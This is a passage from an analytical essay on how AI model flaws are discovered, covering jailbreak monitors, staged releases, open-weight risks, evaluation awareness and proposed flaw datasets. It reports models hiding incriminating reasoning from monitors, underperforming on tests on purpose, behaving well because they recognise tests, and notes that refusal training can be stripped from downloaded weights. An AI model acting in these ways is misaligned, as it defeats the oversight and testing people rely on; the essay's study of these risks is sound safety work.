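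A developer can have a record of an attack without noticing it. Suppose 100 of the 100 million daily conversations contain a new jailbreak, and an automated monitor catches all of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless conversations. Staff would have about 100,000 flagged conversations to read each day, and only about one in 1,000 would contain the jailbreak. A monitor that needed stronger evidence to flag a conversation would produce fewer false alarms but miss some attacks. A model's visible reasoning can also become a less reliable guide. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra much harder to monitor than earlier models and able to alter its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information.

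Providers can also release a model in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes keeping models in isolated environments during research, monitoring them closely while staff use them, and then offering them to customers with further protections. OpenAI took a cautious version of this approach with GPT-6 Astra. It paused parts of its work on the model in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), and Fortune reports that it then planned a limited release because of the model's hacking ability.

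A limited release can reveal rare behaviour while exposing far fewer customers to it. With 1% of customers, the one-in-a-million behaviour would appear about once a day instead of 100 times, and would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once within three days. This assumes that early customers resemble later ones and that somebody recognises the behaviour as a problem. GPT-4o's update had already gone through a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like it.

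The provider's greatest advantage is being able to change a hosted model for everyone at once. The attackers who exploited BeyondTrust's software depended on customers who had not yet installed the fix, but users of a hosted model don't have to install anything. If the provider fixes the model before anyone publishes the flaw, the harm from attacks after publication (C_pub in Rescorla's formula) is close to zero. Reporting the flaw is then worthwhile no matter how unlikely an attacker was to find it independently.

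The calculation is less favourable when a fix is incomplete or when the same input works on other companies' models. Attacks from the 2025 contest also worked on models outside the contest, so publishing an attack after one provider has dealt with it could expose the customers of several others. Piao and colleagues cite proposals for standard reporting forms, legal protection for researchers, and a way to pass reports to everyone affected, as national centres already do for software.

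Changing a model for all users at once can also spread a new problem to them. GPT-4o's flattery reached its users this way, but the ability to update the model centrally also let OpenAI begin removing the flattery within three days.

### Models that people can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can run a copy. Unlike a provider that hosts its model, the developer then cannot watch how people use the model, limit it to a few early customers, or change the copies people have downloaded. The UK AI Security Institute found that people can cheaply remove a downloaded model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests and can switch off any separate monitoring. The developer can publish a corrected version, but the old copies still work.

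A software fix has a similar weakness, since some customers never install it. But most people who run a vulnerable browser would like a safe one, while a person who wants a model without safeguards has good reason to keep the vulnerable copy. The flaw therefore resembles an n-day that remains permanently exploitable by the people most likely to misuse the model.

Publishing weights also gives outside researchers much better access, so they may find flaws that nobody could have found by sending messages to a hosted model. Their findings can improve the next model but cannot protect anyone from the current one, so prevention before release becomes more valuable. The institute reported early evidence that leaving certain harmful material out of the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills, though it was unclear how well this works in practice. Delaying dangerous abilities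 may also provide more time, since the best downloadable models were four to eight months behind the best hosted ones in late 2025.

### Models that behave differently under test

Unlike most ordinary software, an AI model might behave well because it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute confirmed that models can deliberately do worse on tests when told to, subtly enough to be hard to detect. Its researchers tried monitors that read a model's answers and reasoning, and probes that look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. The probes worked well on small models, but both methods were less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task. By late 2025, the institute had not seen a model underperform on purpose without being told to.

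GPT-6 Astra made the question more pressing because, according to Transformer, it was remarkably aware of being evaluated, which raised the concern that it might be behaving well to pass OpenAI's alignment tests. Such awareness makes a good result weaker evidence of alignment, though it does not by itself show that a model behaves differently when tested.

A calculation shows by how much. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a harmful tendency, and that the developer's test would expose the tendency 90% of the time if the model behaved normally. Models without the tendency always pass. Now suppose that a model with the tendency sometimes recognises the test and behaves well during it.

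| How often a harmful model recognises the test | Chance that the test exposes it | Chance that a model is harmful after passing |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 90% | 2.4% |
| Half of the time | 45% | 12% |
| Always | 0% | 20% |

In the last row the developer has learned nothing, because its estimate was already 20% before the test. Repeating the test would not help, because a model that recognises a test will probably recognise it every time. With ordinary software, by contrast, ten times as much testing finds more flaws.

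If models do behave this way, more of their flaws will emerge after release, whatever the developer spends on testing. Outsiders would also gain an advantage unrelated to skill, since a model could not easily tell a researcher with an ordinary account from any other customer. A provider could recover some of the lost information by monitoring real use or building tests from real conversations. The problem should not be overstated, because OpenAI's tests exposed deceptive behaviour in GPT-6.1 Astra before release, although they could not show how much more there was.

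### Records that would give an outside share

No dataset yet shows what share of flaws in AI models outsiders find. Contest results include outsiders' successes but not the staff's, OpenAI's 409 rewards were for security flaws in its products, and the AI Incident Database collects failures that somebody chose to submit. None of these figures should be compared with the 48% for Chromium or the 30% for Firefox.

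A usable dataset would first need an agreed definition of a single flaw, such as one forbidden behaviour in one version of a model, so that a thousand rewordings of an attack did not count as a thousand flaws. Each entry would state whether staff, invited testers, independent researchers, ordinary users or attackers first noticed the flaw, and whether anyone had already been harmed. It would also give separate dates for when the flaw was first noticed, when staff got the model and when customers got it, because without them the Hugging Face break-in would look like a success for testing.

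The entries would need to include problems that developers find and correct before release, which public software records omit. They would also need to give the measured frequency of the behaviour before and after the fix, because a fix may only make it rarer. Recording how many people searched, and for how long, would help distinguish a safer model from one that fewer people had examined. Developers could keep the details of dangerous jailbreaks confidential and still publish the totals.

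Providers of hosted models already have much of this information in their test results, bounty reports and logs. Nobody has the logs for models that people download and run themselves, so most of the flaws attackers find in those models would go uncounted even if developers cooperated fully.
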